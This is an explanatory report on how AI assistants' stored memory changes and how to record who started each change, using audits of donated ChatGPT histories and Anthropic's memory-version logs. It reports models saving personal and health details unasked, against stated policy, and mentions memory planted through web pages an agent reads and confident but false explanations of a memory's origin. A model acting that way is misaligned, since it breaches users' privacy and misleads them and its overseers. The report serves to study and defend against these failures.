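# Tracing who changed an AI assistant's stored state: the user, the system or the model

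## How an assistant's stored state changes

The main parts of an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude are a language model and an application. The model produces text. The application is ordinary software that passes text to the model, runs the actions specified in the model's output and stores the results. Both assistants keep some information after a conversation ends, such as facts about the user, summaries of past chats, settings and notes. This information is the assistant's *stored state*. A *write* creates, edits or deletes an item in that state.

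A person, a rule or schedule in the software, or the model can start a write to an assistant's stored state. The finished entry seldom shows which one did. "Lives in Berlin" reads the same whether the user typed it, a background job assembled it from old chats, or the model took it from a passing remark.

### Stored state, weights and the text of a conversation

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. All users of a model share the same weights, which stay fixed while people chat, so no weight changes when ChatGPT saves the fact that someone is vegetarian. Chats can affect weights more slowly. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the holder of a personal account leaves a data setting on. That process affects later models and everyone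 who uses them, and it is separate from saving a fact to one person's memory.

The *context window* is the text a model can take into account at one time, made up of the current conversation and whatever the application adds. Anthropic says its memory tool, a feature for developers who build their own software on Claude, keeps information outside the context window in files that persist between conversations. Stored state therefore affects an answer only once it is back in the context window, either because the application inserted it at the start of a chat or because the model requested it.

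Memories are the most familiar kind of stored state, but settings and custom instructions also outlast a conversation. Custom instructions are the guidance a ChatGPT user writes about how the assistant should respond. If an assistant can search old chats, the transcripts are stored state too. OpenAI also lists connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that ChatGPT's memory can draw on. An email in Gmail is not part of the assistant's stored state, but a note the assistant keeps about that email is.

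### Five ways a write happens

The simplest case is a user editing the assistant's memory in settings. Claude's memory page lists what the assistant has kept under topics, and the user can open a topic and change its text or delete it. The change then applies to every later conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Editing in ChatGPT is slightly less direct. Since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a user can type a desired change into a box below the memory summary, or highlight a passage and supply a correction. When the user types a change into the box, the software updates the summary to match.

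A user can also tell the assistant in chat to "remember this" or "forget that". The user starts the write, but the model usually has to turn a sentence of conversation into an entry that will make sense months later, out of context. It may shorten the sentence, replace "she" with a name or leave out half of what the user said.

The model may also change stored state without being asked. The developer version of Claude's memory shows best how this works. The model's output contains a *tool call*, a structured request for the application to do something. Anthropic lists six commands, five of which let the model create or overwrite a file, replace text in it, insert a line, delete the file or rename it. The sixth only displays what is stored. Anthropic states that Claude only requests these operations. The developer's application translates the file path into a location in real storage, performs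 the operation and returns the result to the model as text.

A write counts here as the model's own if nobody asked for that particular entry, even though the model has general instructions about memory. In the 2025 version of the tool, Anthropic automatically added an instruction telling Claude to keep its memory folder "up-to-date, coherent and organized" when editing it. Developers could add their own instructions, for instance to restrict notes to a single topic. Saying that a model "decides" to save something means that its output contained a request for a write that nobody had asked for. It implies nothing about deliberation or motive.

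In *background synthesis*, a model goes through many past chats and rewrites memory from them, outside any conversation. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming". In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an entry saying that a user is going to Singapore in July is changed after the trip to say that the user went to Singapore in July 2026, even if the user says nothing in between. Anthropic offers developers a similar process. It is needed, Anthropic's *Dreams* explains, because agents (assistants that carry out longer tasks with tools) write to memory piecemeal as they work, so duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries build up. In a "dream", the model reads the existing memory store and transcripts of past sessions, then produces a new store with duplicates merged, stale entries replaced and new observations added. The old store is unchanged, so a developer who dislikes the new one can discard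 it.

Finally, a rule can delete or reorder items. If a ChatGPT user switches off the option to reference chat history, OpenAI schedules what the assistant had remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. If a Claude user switches off the saving of sensitive topics, the software removes the sensitive items already in memory. These deletions require no judgement about individual entries. It is less clear whether reordering follows a fixed rule. In October 2025 ChatGPT began to manage saved memories automatically, keeping some prominent and moving others to the background so that the list would not fill up. OpenAI named recency and how often the user talks about a topic as factors in the choice, but a fixed formula, a model's judgement or a mixture of the two could take these into account.

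Whether deleting a conversation also changes an assistant's memory can depend on small design choices. Under Claude's older memory system, deleting a conversation caused the next daily update to remove it from the memory summary. Under the newer one, Anthropic leaves the related entries in place when a conversation expires or the user deletes it, and the user has to remove them separately.

### Three classes of change

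The party whose act or decision starts a write is its *initiator*, and the initiator gives each write its class.

- A *user-triggered change* is a write that a person starts by an explicit command or a direct edit.
- A *system-triggered change* is a write that a fixed rule, a schedule or a background job starts.
- A *model-initiated change* is a write that the model decides to make during a conversation or task without anyone having told it to make it.

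Users trigger changes to the stored state by editing settings or giving "remember this" commands. The model initiates changes when it makes tool calls without being prompted. The system triggers changes through background synthesis and expiry rules, which otherwise have little in common.

A change counts as user-triggered even if the person who triggers it is not the person the memory describes. When the owner of an organisation's Claude account turns memory off for the organisation, Anthropic immediately deletes every member's entries. The owner's command triggers these deletions, but members see only that their memories are gone. Parents who have linked a teenager's ChatGPT account to their own can also manage some of the teenager's memory controls.

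Settings also complicate attribution because they are stored state themselves. Switching off chat-history reference is a user-triggered change to a setting, while the deletions that follow within 30 days are system-triggered changes to memories. It is safer to treat the switch and the deletions as two writes with two initiators, since the user may have wanted only to stop the assistant from bringing up old conversations. Crediting the user with the whole chain would also be defensible, and it is clearly right for "Reset memory", where the user expressly orders a deletion.

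### How ChatGPT's memory developed

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024. According to its announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask the assistant to remember something specific or "let it pick up details itself". Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea got the feature at the end of April, and free users had it by September. The feature produced a list of separate entries called *saved memories*.

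OpenAI's later accounts of this period emphasise memories saved at the user's request. An April 2025 update to the same announcement described saved memories as things "you've asked it to remember", and OpenAI wrote in 2026 that the feature had relied on strong cues, giving an explicit instruction as its example. The current help page gives a fuller account, in which saved memories are details the user asked for or details ChatGPT saved as useful context. This account is more believable, because in late April 2025 OpenAI announced that it was optimising when GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, saved memories, and there would have been little to optimise if the model had saved only on command. So the model was initiating some changes from the first test, though how common they were compared with requests would have to be measured. The 2025 adjustment also means that a remark that led to no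 saved memory one week could lead to one the next, even if the user had changed no settings.

Background synthesis also began in April 2025, when ChatGPT became able to draw on past conversations beyond the saved list. OpenAI later described this as the first version of dreaming. The two systems ran side by side for the next year. Saved memories were discrete entries written during a conversation, while the material from chat history was looser and could change whenever the software reassessed what was useful to keep. In June 2025, free users received a lighter version that provided only short-term continuity.

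In the architecture OpenAI introduced in June 2026, the background process manages memory. OpenAI had found that saved memories tended to go stale, and it judged the first version of dreaming insufficient on its own. The new version continually updates a body of memory and shows the user a summary of it. The rollout began on June 4 with Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI reduced the computing needed to serve free users by a factor of roughly five, which made it practical to extend the system to them over the following weeks. Users who prefer the old list of saved memories can switch back to it where the option is available.

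The difference between saved memories and synthesised summaries matters when tracing where a memory came from. A saved memory was created at one moment in one chat, even if nobody recorded which chat, whereas a sentence in a synthesised summary may draw on dozens of conversations, and the synthesis job may have reworded it many times since. OpenAI evaluates the system on whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current over time. These objectives all concern the quality of later answers, so a system could do well on each of them and still be unable to show a user why a particular sentence is in the summary.

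### Claude's move in the other direction

Anthropic's memory feature for the Claude app started with background synthesis. Anthropic released it in 2025, first to organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans (*Bringing memory to teams at work*), then to individual subscribers from October 2025 and free users in March 2026. The software summarised the user's conversations and combined the results into a single synthesis, which it refreshed every 24 hours and supplied as context to each new chat outside a project. Users could also tell Claude what to remember, and that edit took effect in the next conversation, without waiting for the daily refresh.

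Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during a conversation. Anthropic's *Release notes* date the change to July 10, 2026. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced it publicly on August 25, along with several new features. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* supports the earlier date, reporting that users had already been able to see memories by topic for some weeks. The daily summary remains available on Enterprise plans.

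In Anthropic's example, a user mentions that a project deadline has moved to September, and the next conversation starts from the new date without the user having to say "remember this". Under the old system, the same remark would have reached memory through the next daily run. The resulting entry might be the same, but the write is now model-initiated rather than system-triggered.

Within about five weeks, OpenAI shifted ChatGPT's memory from writes inside the conversation towards a background job, and Anthropic shifted Claude's from a background job to writes inside the conversation. Both kept explicit commands and manual edits, but neither made memory depend on them. These changes don't establish a settled philosophy, since Anthropic had launched its own scheduled "dreaming" for developers in May 2026, shortly before it removed background synthesis from most of another product.

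### Four questions inside "who did it?"

A user who finds an unexpected memory will ask who put it there. This is at least four separate questions, and each can have a different answer.

*Who started the write?* This is the question about the initiator, and it alone settles the class.

The *content source* of a write is where the saved information came from. Suppose a user tells the assistant to save the address in an email from her landlord. She started the write, but the landlord's email is the content source, and if the address is wrong, the error is his. ChatGPT's memory can draw on files and connected apps as well as chats, so the source may be a text that the user has never read closely.

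Permission to store information often comes well before the write and covers a whole category. By default, Claude does not store topics such as health or religion. Once a user turns on the setting for sensitive topics, the model can save a gluten allergy without being asked. The setting authorises that write, even if the user turned it on weeks earlier. In an organisation, the owner must allow the category before a member can opt in. Users can also request writes that they cannot authorise. Anthropic does not let Claude save government ID numbers or immigration status, even if the user asks.

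*Which component carried it out?* With the developer memory tool, the application always carries out the write, whoever started it. A log that lists the application as the actor for every change would be accurate, but a reader couldn't use it to answer any of the other questions.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming, a scheduled process that uses past sessions to update memory. A developer can either let it update memory automatically or review the changes before they take effect. With review switched on, almost every part of a change has a different source: the schedule starts the work, past sessions supply the content, a model writes the entries, a person approves them and software stores them.

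The distinctions also help with ordinary complaints. A user who says "I never told it that" can mean that she never said it, that she said it but never asked the assistant to keep it, or that she didn't know memory was on. The first is a claim about the content source, the second about the initiator and the third about authorisation, so an engineer would look in a different place for each.

### An example: the nurse in Berlin

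A hypothetical user asks an assistant to help her compare rental contracts and mentions that she is moving to Berlin. She does not ask it to save this, but memory has been on since she opened her account, and during the chat the model saves the entry "lives in Berlin". That night a background job merges it with "works as a nurse", an entry from an earlier conversation, to make "nurse in Berlin". Weeks later she notices the entry and corrects it in settings, because she lives in Berlin but works in Potsdam.

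| Step | Who started it | Content source | Who authorised it | What carried it out | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She mentions the move | – | – | – | – | No write to memory |
| "Lives in Berlin" appears | The model | Her remark, as the model read it | The user, by leaving memory on | The application | Model-initiated |
| "Nurse in Berlin" replaces two entries | The schedule | The two earlier entries | The user, by the same setting | The background job, with a model choosing the words | System-triggered |
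| She corrects the entry | The user | The user | The user | The application | User-triggered |

Her remark supplied the content of the first write but did not initiate it. The content also changed slightly, since she said she was moving and the entry records her as already living there. If the move falls through, the memory will be false even though everything she said was true.

The nightly merge is hard to classify. The definitions make it system-triggered, because a schedule started it and no conversation was under way. But the schedule only determined that a job would run that night. A model chose to combine these two entries as "nurse in Berlin", and that choice introduced the mistake. Each original entry was compatible with a job in Potsdam, but the merged one suggests that she works in Berlin, which she had never said.

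One could argue on these grounds that the merge was model-initiated. The model had a general instruction to tidy memory but no instruction to make this particular change, and the same is true of a model that saves a note in the middle of a chat. The difference is that the merge ran on a schedule, while a message from the user triggers the model in a chat. This difference does little to explain the wording, but it matters a lot for preventing the write, because switching off the job would have prevented the merge but not the unprompted save of "lives in Berlin".

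This report classifies a change by who or what initiated it, so the merge counts as system-triggered, and states separately that a model wrote the text. Without that statement the label would mislead, because a 30-day deletion rule and a nightly synthesis are both system-triggered. Anyone who knows the deletion rule can predict what it will do, but someone who knows when the synthesis runs can predict almost nothing about what the model will write.

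Her correction can also have mixed origins. In settings, she types the new text herself. If she had instead told the assistant in a chat that she works in Potsdam, she would still have triggered the change, but the model would probably have chosen the words. Either way, the job can read the corrected entry the following night.

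## Who starts memory changes in practice, and why it matters

The nurse in the example never asked the assistant to save where she lives. Most saved memories in real ChatGPT accounts also seem to come about without a request. Two research groups examined histories donated by users and looked at the message before every saved memory. Both found that users explicitly asked the assistant to remember or forget something in fewer than one in twenty of these messages.

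### Two audits of donated histories

Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's memory store, but users can download their own data and share it. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues collected 300 histories this way between July 2025 and January 2026. They recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only people with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants requested their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and received $5 for their conversations plus smaller sums for a survey and other files.

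In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the histories of 80 of these people. About a third lived in the United States and most of the rest in Europe, and nearly three quarters were men. ChatGPT created, updated and deleted saved memories through an internal tool called "bio", which left the message "model set context updated" in the conversation record. The researchers searched for that message and traced it back to the model's call to the tool, which contained the text of the memory, and to the user message just before it. They found 2,050 entries in 1,058 conversations, from 65 of the 80 people.

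They then searched the preceding user messages for wording such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". Only 84 messages (4.1%) matched. These came from 25 people, so more than a third of the users with any entries had apparently given a memory command, but only about three times each on average.

Zaman and Hoque (*Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger and very different group. They used data from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (*How People Use ChatGPT*, 2026), who paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete histories between December 2025 and February 2026. A script on each participant's machine removed names and contact details before upload. The participants came from Clickworker, a site for paid online micro-tasks, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella caution that the sample does not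 represent the four countries' populations. Two thirds of participants were men, and all were comfortable enough with computers to export their data.

Using phrase matching, Zaman and Hoque found that 4.64% of memory entries, or about 327 of 7,051, followed an explicit command. The entries came from 766 of the 1,057 users who had more than ten messages, and some of the others may have switched memory off. The researchers compiled phrases for giving a memory command in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. They searched for exact keywords first, then for near matches to catch typing errors and variant spellings. A near match had to be at least 80% similar, measured by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. They chose this threshold after reading 200 messages. A looser one counted "do you remember the news?" as a command, and a stricter one missed real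 commands with typing errors.

The two percentages are close even though the samples differ a lot. But they come from nearly the same method, so any flaw in it would affect both.

*FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of five commercial assistants, compared what they disclosed about a user with and without cues that they might take as a request to save. The cues raised the share of personal attributes disclosed in answer to a general question about memory by 28.9 percentage points for Claude and 27.7 for Microsoft's Copilot, but by only 2.4 for ChatGPT. The small increase for ChatGPT is consistent with it saving much the same things whether or not anyone asks, though this evidence is indirect because an assistant may store things it does not disclose. The differences between products are a reason not to apply ChatGPT's 4% to other assistants.

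### What the entries contained

OpenAI states in *Your Year with ChatGPT* that ChatGPT is trained not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label every memory entry using the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing "special category" data, which includes health, religion, ethnic origin and political opinions. About a third of participants had health information in memory. The model also labelled 52% of entries as describing a mental state, most often a wish or a goal. The researchers then built Attribution Shield, a tool that rewords questions to reveal less about the person asking.

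The audit does not report how many sensitive entries followed a request, but its totals give a minimum for how many did not. About 140 of the 2,050 entries (7%) contained special-category data, and only 84 entries of any kind followed a detected request. Even if all 84 contained special-category data, roughly 60 sensitive entries would have no detected request. This estimate is uncertain because GPT-4o's privacy labels matched the human annotators' only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries.

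Zaman and Hoque used Meta's Llama 3.3 model to label entries and report health disclosures in 2,899 of them, or 41%. But the same model gave 5,760 entries a risk score of 1, which means that the text contains no personal health data. Only 1,291 entries, about 18%, scored higher, so at least 1,600 entries have both a health label and a score that contradicts it. The most common health label probably explains much of this, because it covers age, gender and occupation, which are relevant to health only when they accompany a medical question. The 18% figure is safer to use.

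They also argue that memory selectively turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. Individual entries may well do this, but the totals give little support to the general claim. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, and the share of high-risk and extreme-risk items was about 3.6% in both.

In the Dash audit, an average of 84% of the words in a memory entry also appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included earlier memories written by ChatGPT. The abstract presents this word overlap as the share of memories directly grounded in the user's context. The overlap was 47% when entries were compared with only the message that led to the write, and 63% when they were compared with all the user's messages in the conversation up to that point. The overlap rises partly because a longer text will contain more of any entry's words.

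In a second, more informative measure, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Human annotators agreed with it about 94% of the time on 50 entries. Some of ChatGPT's low ratings were undeserved, because the information had come from an uploaded file that the judge could not see. Others were justified, as when a user's request for "bands like Nirvana" led to an entry stating that the user likes Nirvana. On this evidence, most unrequested memories were reasonably accurate, but a user with dozens of entries should expect to find a few doubtful ones.

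### What a missing command can establish

Both audits infer who initiated a change from the wording of one message, so they can err in either direction. A search for "remember" and "save" will miss "from now on, answer me in Italian", a "yes, please" in reply to an offer to save something, or a request made three messages earlier. The trigger words that Dash and colleagues list are all English, yet 30 of the 65 users with entries wrote mainly in other languages. Zaman and Hoque covered four languages but none of Nigeria's indigenous ones. A simple keyword search may also mistake "how do I save money?" or "the grocery store" for a memory command. Neither audit reports checking its final classification of requests against a hand-labelled sample, so the true share could be above or below 4%.

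These errors are unlikely to overturn the main finding. For half of the entries in the Dash audit to have been requested, the search would have to have missed a request in 941 of the 1,966 unmatched messages, or nearly half of them, which is implausible. The audit supports the conclusion that the great majority of saved memories followed no explicit request, but the 96% figure is approximate.

The audits provide much less evidence about consent. Zaman and Hoque write that over 95% of entries arose without explicit user prompts or consent, but their method can only detect prompts. Some users know about memory, leave it on deliberately and are glad they don't have to manage it.

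Leaving memory on isn't proof of agreement either. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group of participants believed that memory lasts only within a single chat. One participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) learned during the interview itself that assistants keep memories at all. People who don't know about long-term storage cannot have agreed to it by leaving the setting on. If users saw a notice when a memory was saved and did nothing, that would be better evidence, since they would at least have had a chance to object. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT tells users when it saves or updates a memory. But Zaman and Hoque found in their own trials that the notice did not always appear, and they could not tell from the donated histories how often it did.

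The audits also cannot separate the model's decision from a rule in the software. Dash and colleagues attribute unrequested entries to ChatGPT as a whole, and Zaman and Hoque often describe them as background extraction. "Background" is inaccurate here because, according to OpenAI, saved memories were written only during a conversation. Each entry the researchers found began with a call to the bio tool in the model's output. When nobody had asked for the entry, the most natural reading is that the model initiated the change, but the exported record could look the same if the application had forced a call whenever a message contained, say, "my name is". The 96% figure therefore estimates how often no user request appeared, and fixed rules may account for an unknown share of it.

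### How far the figures apply to ChatGPT now

Both collections ended before OpenAI made background synthesis the core of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026. Neither audit counted what the first version of dreaming wrote, so their counts are incomplete even for the period they cover.

The figures apply best to people who have switched back to the old list of saved memories, although OpenAI may since have changed when the model saves something. For everyone else, the share of unrequested writes has probably not fallen, because background synthesis does not wait for a command. Most of those writes used to be model-initiated, but under the new system most should be system-triggered. This is an inference from OpenAI's description of the design, and neither audit can test it.

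The audits would be difficult to repeat because, as far as Zaman and Hoque know, ChatGPT's data export no longer contains memory entries. They found no comparable record for Claude or Google's Gemini.

### How much to trust an entry, and who may change it

An entry that a user typed herself is good evidence that she believes it and wants the assistant to act on it, while an entry the model chose to save is evidence only that she said something similar. The nurse said only that she was moving, but the model saved "lives in Berlin". If she later asks which city's resident parking permit she can apply for, the assistant should first check whether she has moved. Once she has written in settings that she lives in Berlin and works in Potsdam, asking again would be tiresome.

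Who initiated a memory change is only a rough guide to the entry's accuracy. A user can ask for an entry whose source is wrong, as with the landlord's email, and the model can save her exact words without being asked. The accuracy ratings from Dash and colleagues do not separate requested from unrequested entries, so we can't tell from them whether requested ones are more reliable. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion agent, recommends that memory views separate users' explicit statements from the system's interpretations, and show the source conversation and relevant dates. An assistant needs to distinguish how the content arose as well as who initiated the change. In the "Nurse in Berlin" example, knowing that a schedule started the merge gives a reader reason to be careful, but the reader can find out which part to doubt only from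 the two earlier entries.

Who initiated a change matters more for deciding whether the assistant may overwrite an entry. OpenAI already makes a similar distinction on its help page, explaining that information derived from chat history can change over time, unlike an explicit saved memory. There are good reasons to let software revise memory. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* quotes OpenAI's complaint that saved memories could contradict each other, with "I'm training for a marathon" sitting beside "I sprained my ankle". But some users had come to depend on entries staying the same. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user says they had used saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer" and found the new system very disruptive.

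After the nurse corrects her entry, the next nightly job may read both the correction and her old chats about Berlin. If nothing marks the correction as hers, it gets no priority over the chats, and the job could write "nurse in Berlin" again. A participant in the companion-agent study similarly complained that the agent understood a correction at once, but "later it would forget again".

A good rule is that the job may freely revise text that a model wrote but must ask before it changes text the user wrote. This is better than locking every entry the user has edited, because locked entries can become wrong. She may start working in Berlin next year and mention it in a chat, for example, and a locked entry about where she works would then be out of date. The software can only follow this rule if it has recorded who made each change.

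### What to undo, and where to look for a fault

Suppose the nurse notices "nurse in Berlin" and, instead of correcting it, presses an undo button. If the button deletes the entry, she also loses the fact that she is a nurse. The system triggered the merge, so undoing it means restoring "lives in Berlin" and "works as a nurse" as separate entries. If she objects to the model's original decision to save her city, undo should remove Berlin and keep her occupation. If she presses undo just after making her own correction, she presumably wants the previous text back, including the mistake.

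Undoing an automatic write also requires preventing it from happening again. When OpenAI launched memory, it said that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations" and that deleting a chat does not erase them. OpenAI now advises users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to remove the information from anywhere else it appears. The nurse would therefore have to find an old conversation about rental contracts. If she deletes only the saved memory, the background job may find Berlin in that chat and save it again.

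ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" control, which reduces references to a piece of information but leaves its source in place. Some plans offer version history for saved memories, which can restore older text. But unless the history records who or what initiated each change, it isn't enough to carry out an instruction such as "reverse last night's update and keep my own edits".

Knowing who initiated a change also lets an engineer trace where a fault began. The two mistakes in the Berlin entry have different causes, so fixing one would not prevent the other. To explain "lives in", the engineer would check the guidance the model had about when and how to save in chat. To explain the implied workplace, they would check the instructions for merging entries. If an entry matches nothing the user said, the engineer must also consider that someone planted it through a document or web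 page the model read.

In some cases, whether a memory change is a fault depends on who initiated it. Suppose the nurse mentioned during the flat search that she is pregnant and needs a second bedroom, and later finds "is pregnant" in memory. If she asked the assistant to save it, the feature worked as intended. If the model saved it unprompted, it did what OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT not to do. The entry reads the same either way, so counting health entries can't show how many were breaches.

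### What the assistant can truthfully answer

Before she makes any correction, the nurse asks the assistant why it thinks she works in Berlin. An accurate answer would be that she mentioned moving to Berlin in one chat and being a nurse in another, and that an automatic update later combined the two. "You told me" would be false. To answer accurately, the assistant needs the earlier entries, the chats they came from and a record that the update ran on a schedule. If it has only the words "nurse in Berlin", it can truthfully say only that the entry is in its memory and that it does not know how the entry got there. A language model can easily produce a more confident explanation, but its accuracy has to be tested separately.

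ChatGPT now shows a list called Sources below some responses. It contains items that contributed to personalisation, such as a past chat or a saved memory, although OpenAI warns that it may not include every factor. If the list shows the chat about rental contracts, the nurse learns where Berlin came from, but not whether she asked the assistant to save it, the model chose to, or a job added it overnight.

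Not every user wants to know who changed a memory. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, one participant thought that controls over what carries across sessions would probably be overwhelming and added, "the less I know, the better", yet still wanted a way to make the assistant forget personal health symptoms. Another wanted control only over who could access the account. These answers are a reason not to show a full history with every memory, but a weaker reason not to keep one. A user who is indifferent today may want to know who started a change once a memory causes trouble, and nobody can reconstruct that later unless the software recorded it at the time.

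## Recording who acted at the moment of each change

The best time to record who started a write is when it happens, and the application is the best part of the assistant to do it. Every save, merge, correction and deletion of the nurse's entries goes through the application, so it can log them all, including deletions by an expiry rule, which involve no model.

The application also has better evidence than the model about who is acting. When the nurse edits an entry in settings, the application has already checked her login, and when a nightly job begins, its scheduler has started the job. The model has only text as evidence. If a web page contains the sentence "the user would like you to remember this", the model may mistake it for a request from the user, but the application can log that the text came from a web page.

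A simpler design would have the model state who asked for each write, but that statement would be open to the same errors as the memory itself, because the model generates both. A model that turns "I'm moving to Berlin" into "lives in Berlin" could also mistake a passing remark for a request to save it. The statement may still be worth keeping if it is labeled as the model's claim.

Working out who made a change is much harder afterwards, as the audits of donated ChatGPT histories showed. If those histories had included what triggered each write, the researchers could have distinguished writes made by a fixed rule from writes the model chose to make, and they would have had to infer far less from users' wording.

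### Anthropic's record of a memory change

Anthropic publishes the format of one such record, used in Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for developers and stores their memory. The memory tool described earlier leaves storage to the developer. An agent's memory is a set of text files called a *memory store*, which the agent edits with the same tools it uses for other files. A *session* is one run of an agent and can contain a long conversation. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory adds a *memory version* to that memory's history.

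In an earlier edition of its code library, Anthropic lists thirteen fields for each version of a memory. Four identify the record: the IDs of the version, the memory and the store, and a label for the type of record. The memory's ID still works after someone deletes the memory, so a developer can retrieve its history up to and including the deletion.

The *operation* field contains "created", "modified" or "deleted". Moving or renaming a file counts as a modification, because the version also includes the file's *path*, its location in the store. An update that changes nothing produces no new version. Other fields hold the time of the write, the full text at that point and its size. The version for a deletion has no text, so a developer has to open the previous version to see what was deleted.

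The *content hash* is a 64-character string computed from the text. In practice, two different texts never have the same hash, so software can detect a change by comparing hashes. To help prevent accidental overwriting, an update can include the hash of the text the writer last read, and the platform rejects the update if the stored text has changed since. The hash also helps with attribution by showing when a change brought back old text. The platform has no restore command, so a developer restores an old version by copying its text into a new update. That update looks like any other modification, except that its hash matches the earlier version's.

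Two more fields record the removal of content from the history. The last field, *created by*, identifies the actor. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists four types of actor.

| Actor type | What the record contains | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| User | A user ID | A person makes the change, for example in the Anthropic Console, the website where developers manage their agents |
| API key | The key's ID | A program calls the platform directly and identifies itself with a key |
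| Service account | The account's ID | An automated program logs in under an account of its own |
| Agent session | The session's ID | An agent makes the change during a session |

The platform records the actor's ID at the time of the write and never updates it, so the ID may belong to a user or session that no longer exists.

This is enough for many purposes. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* promised that developers could tell which agent and session a memory came from, and the record lets them do so. A developer who learns that an agent read a malicious web page can list everything the agent wrote in that session. However, the documentation covers only the developer platform, and the Claude app may keep a different record.

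### One label for all three classes

The session actor contains the session's ID but nothing about the person or key that started the session. A comment in the code library describes this limit: "attribution answers who made the write, not who is ultimately responsible".

Suppose the nurse's assistant runs on Managed Agents. If she types "remember that I live in Berlin", the agent edits a file and the platform records the session as the actor. The platform does the same if she only mentions the move and the model decides to save it. If both happen in one conversation, even the session ID is the same. A nightly merge can also be recorded this way, because a developer can schedule an agent to do it, and that agent also works in a session. So "agent session" can refer to a change initiated by the user, the model or the system.

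The API key has a similar problem. The nurse uses an app that somebody else built, and she has no account in the Anthropic Console. When she corrects an entry on the app's settings page, the app would send her correction to Anthropic with its own key, and the record would contain that key. If the app also deletes entries after a year, the records of those deletions would contain the same key. Only the "user" type points clearly to a person, and that person will usually work for the developer.

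### What the session's history adds

A developer can learn more by looking up the session. Anthropic's *Session event stream* describes a list of events that includes the messages sent to the agent and the agent's tool calls, each with an ID and a time. The developer can find the call that changed the file and read the messages before it. The Console makes this easier because, according to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*, it displays the changes a session made to memory and can open the session at a particular event. The ChatGPT audits used the same method, but without access to the whole conversation.

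The documented fields of a version do not include the tool call's ID, so the developer still has to match versions to calls by comparing paths and times. Comparing the text may fail, because an agent can also change a file by running a script, and the new text may not appear in that call. Copying the call's ID into the version would solve this with almost no extra work.

Finding out who started the session is harder. The sample session in Anthropic's *Create Session* has seventeen fields, and none identifies the person or key that started it. Developers can attach up to 16 labels of their own, so a careful developer could add the nurse's user ID to every session. The sample also has a field for a *deployment*, a saved configuration that starts sessions on a schedule. Each attempt to start a session this way produces a separate run record, which gives the trigger as "schedule" or "manual",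 according to Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*. To find the trigger, a developer has to go from the memory version to the session, and from there to the run. If someone has since deleted the session, the developer may not be able to do this.

Event names can also be misleading. A scheduled session can begin with an event called "user.message" even though nobody types a message when it starts. The developer wrote the text when setting up the schedule, so a reader who takes the name literally will wrongly think a person started the nightly merge.

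Approvals have the same weakness. A developer can require confirmation before a tool runs, and the history then contains an event called "user.tool_confirmation". But the developer's software sends that event, and one of Anthropic's code samples approves every pending call automatically. The event shows that the software allowed the write, but whether a person looked at it depends on how the developer built the app. Even when a person did approve the write, the approval shows who authorised it but not who started it.

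### How other systems record a cause

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published a general vocabulary for provenance. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) distinguishes *entities*, such as a file; *activities*, such as editing it; and *agents*, which bear some responsibility for what happens. In the Berlin example, the memory entry is an entity and the nightly merge is an activity. The nurse and the software that runs the merge are both agents.

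*Attribution* links an entity to an agent, and *association* links an activity to an agent. *Delegation* links an agent to a second agent on whose behalf it acts, and that second agent keeps some of the responsibility. In Moreau and Missier's example, a student publishes a web page on a university department's instructions, and the record can include both the student and the department. A model that saves an address at its user's request acts for the user in much the same way.

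PROV also has a relation for the trigger that starts an activity. In a chat, the user's message triggers the model's turn whether the user ordered the change or the model chose to make it, so this relation does not distinguish the two cases. Delegation does not either, because Moreau and Missier define it broadly enough to include an agent that helps someone on its own initiative. A model that saves a fact unasked could therefore count as the user's delegate. PROV has good terms for who was involved in a write, but a developer would have to add a label for whether anyone requested it.

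Home Assistant, open-source software for controlling lights, heating and other household devices, has a simpler scheme that many people already use. It attaches a *context* to each change. According to Home Assistant's *State and state object*, the context has an ID, the ID of the user who started the change, and a parent ID that identifies the context that caused this one. In an example from the project's data documentation, a resident, Paulus, comes home and his phone's status changes to "home", which starts an automation that turns on the living-room light. The automation gets a new context whose parent is the context of the phone's change, so anyone who finds the light on can trace it back to his arrival.

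Home Assistant gives an automation a separate context so that it does not inherit the privileges of whoever triggered it. An assistant's memory needs the same separation, because a user's message may trigger a write without giving the model permission to make it.

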